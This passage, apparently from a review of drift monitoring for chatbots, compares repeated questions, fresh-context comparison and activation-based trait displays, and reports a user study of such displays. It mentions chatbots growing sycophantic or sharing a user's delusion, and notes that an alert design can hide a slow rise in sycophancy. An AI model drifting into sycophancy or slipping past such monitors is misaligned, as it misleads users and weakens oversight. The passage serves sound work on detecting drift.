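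A monitor that treats every difference from the reference as a fault would reward a model for ignoring what users tell it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including 100 cases in which the model should use stored information, alongside 400 in which that information shouldn't affect its answer. A drift monitor similarly needs cases in which the conversation should change the model's answer.

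### Showing the change to the user

A developer can show users how the model's internal readings have changed and let them judge, instead of setting off an alarm. In the experiment by Karny and colleagues, 81 participants saw no readings, 85 saw a fixed chart of the trait scores that the system prompt produced, and 80 saw scores that changed after every message.

Each participant first chatted with one chatbot for ten minutes without a display, then with another under their group's condition. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant and the other was willing to play characters. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers measured how far these ratings were from the conversation's average activation scores.

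The two groups with a display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than the group without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing display than with the fixed one. These effects are modest, and the benefit appeared mostly with the role-playing chatbot. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the model, although their ratings didn't support this.

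However, the researchers judged accuracy against the same scores the display showed, so people's ratings moved closer to the display but not necessarily to the model's real behaviour. One participant gave the chatbot the highest rating for empathy because its replies seemed kind, but its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treat this as the participant's error, but the score could also have been wrong.

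The researchers also compared ratings with the scores at the end of the chat, which matter more than the average for detecting drift. The changing display again had no significant advantage over the fixed one.

The interface's chart shows a trait's whole path, including a slow rise, but its alerts mark the trait that has changed most since the previous turn, however small the change. If sycophancy rises by 0.02 per turn while empathy jumps up and down by 0.3, the alert will always point to empathy. The alert also switches the chart to empathy, so the user won't see the rise in sycophancy without selecting that trait.

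### What each method needs and would miss

| | Repeated questions | Fresh-context comparison | Display for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Text only | Text, or activations | Activations |
| Extra computation | One reply per question | One reply per request checked | Very little |
| What it relies on | Good answers at the start | Good behaviour in a fresh context | Directions that keep their meaning |
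| Drift it would miss | On subjects nobody asks about | On requests nobody checks | In traits not shown, or that the user ignores |

The display takes the least compute, but it is the method most affected if what the directions represent changes. The other two methods can compare the replies, so they don't depend on any direction.

The display also leaves the decision to the user. A user who has come to share a delusion with a chatbot may dismiss a rising sycophancy score as a mistake, or not look at it. A developer can run the other two checks without relying on the user's judgment.

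A fresh-context comparison is the best of the three methods for finding drift that nobody predicted, because it uses the user's own request. Repeated questions are better for tracking a known risk, because answers to the same question at turns 1, 40 and 80, for example, can be compared directly. Neither method requires the drift to happen in a single detectable step, but both need a rule for how different an answer must be to count as drift.
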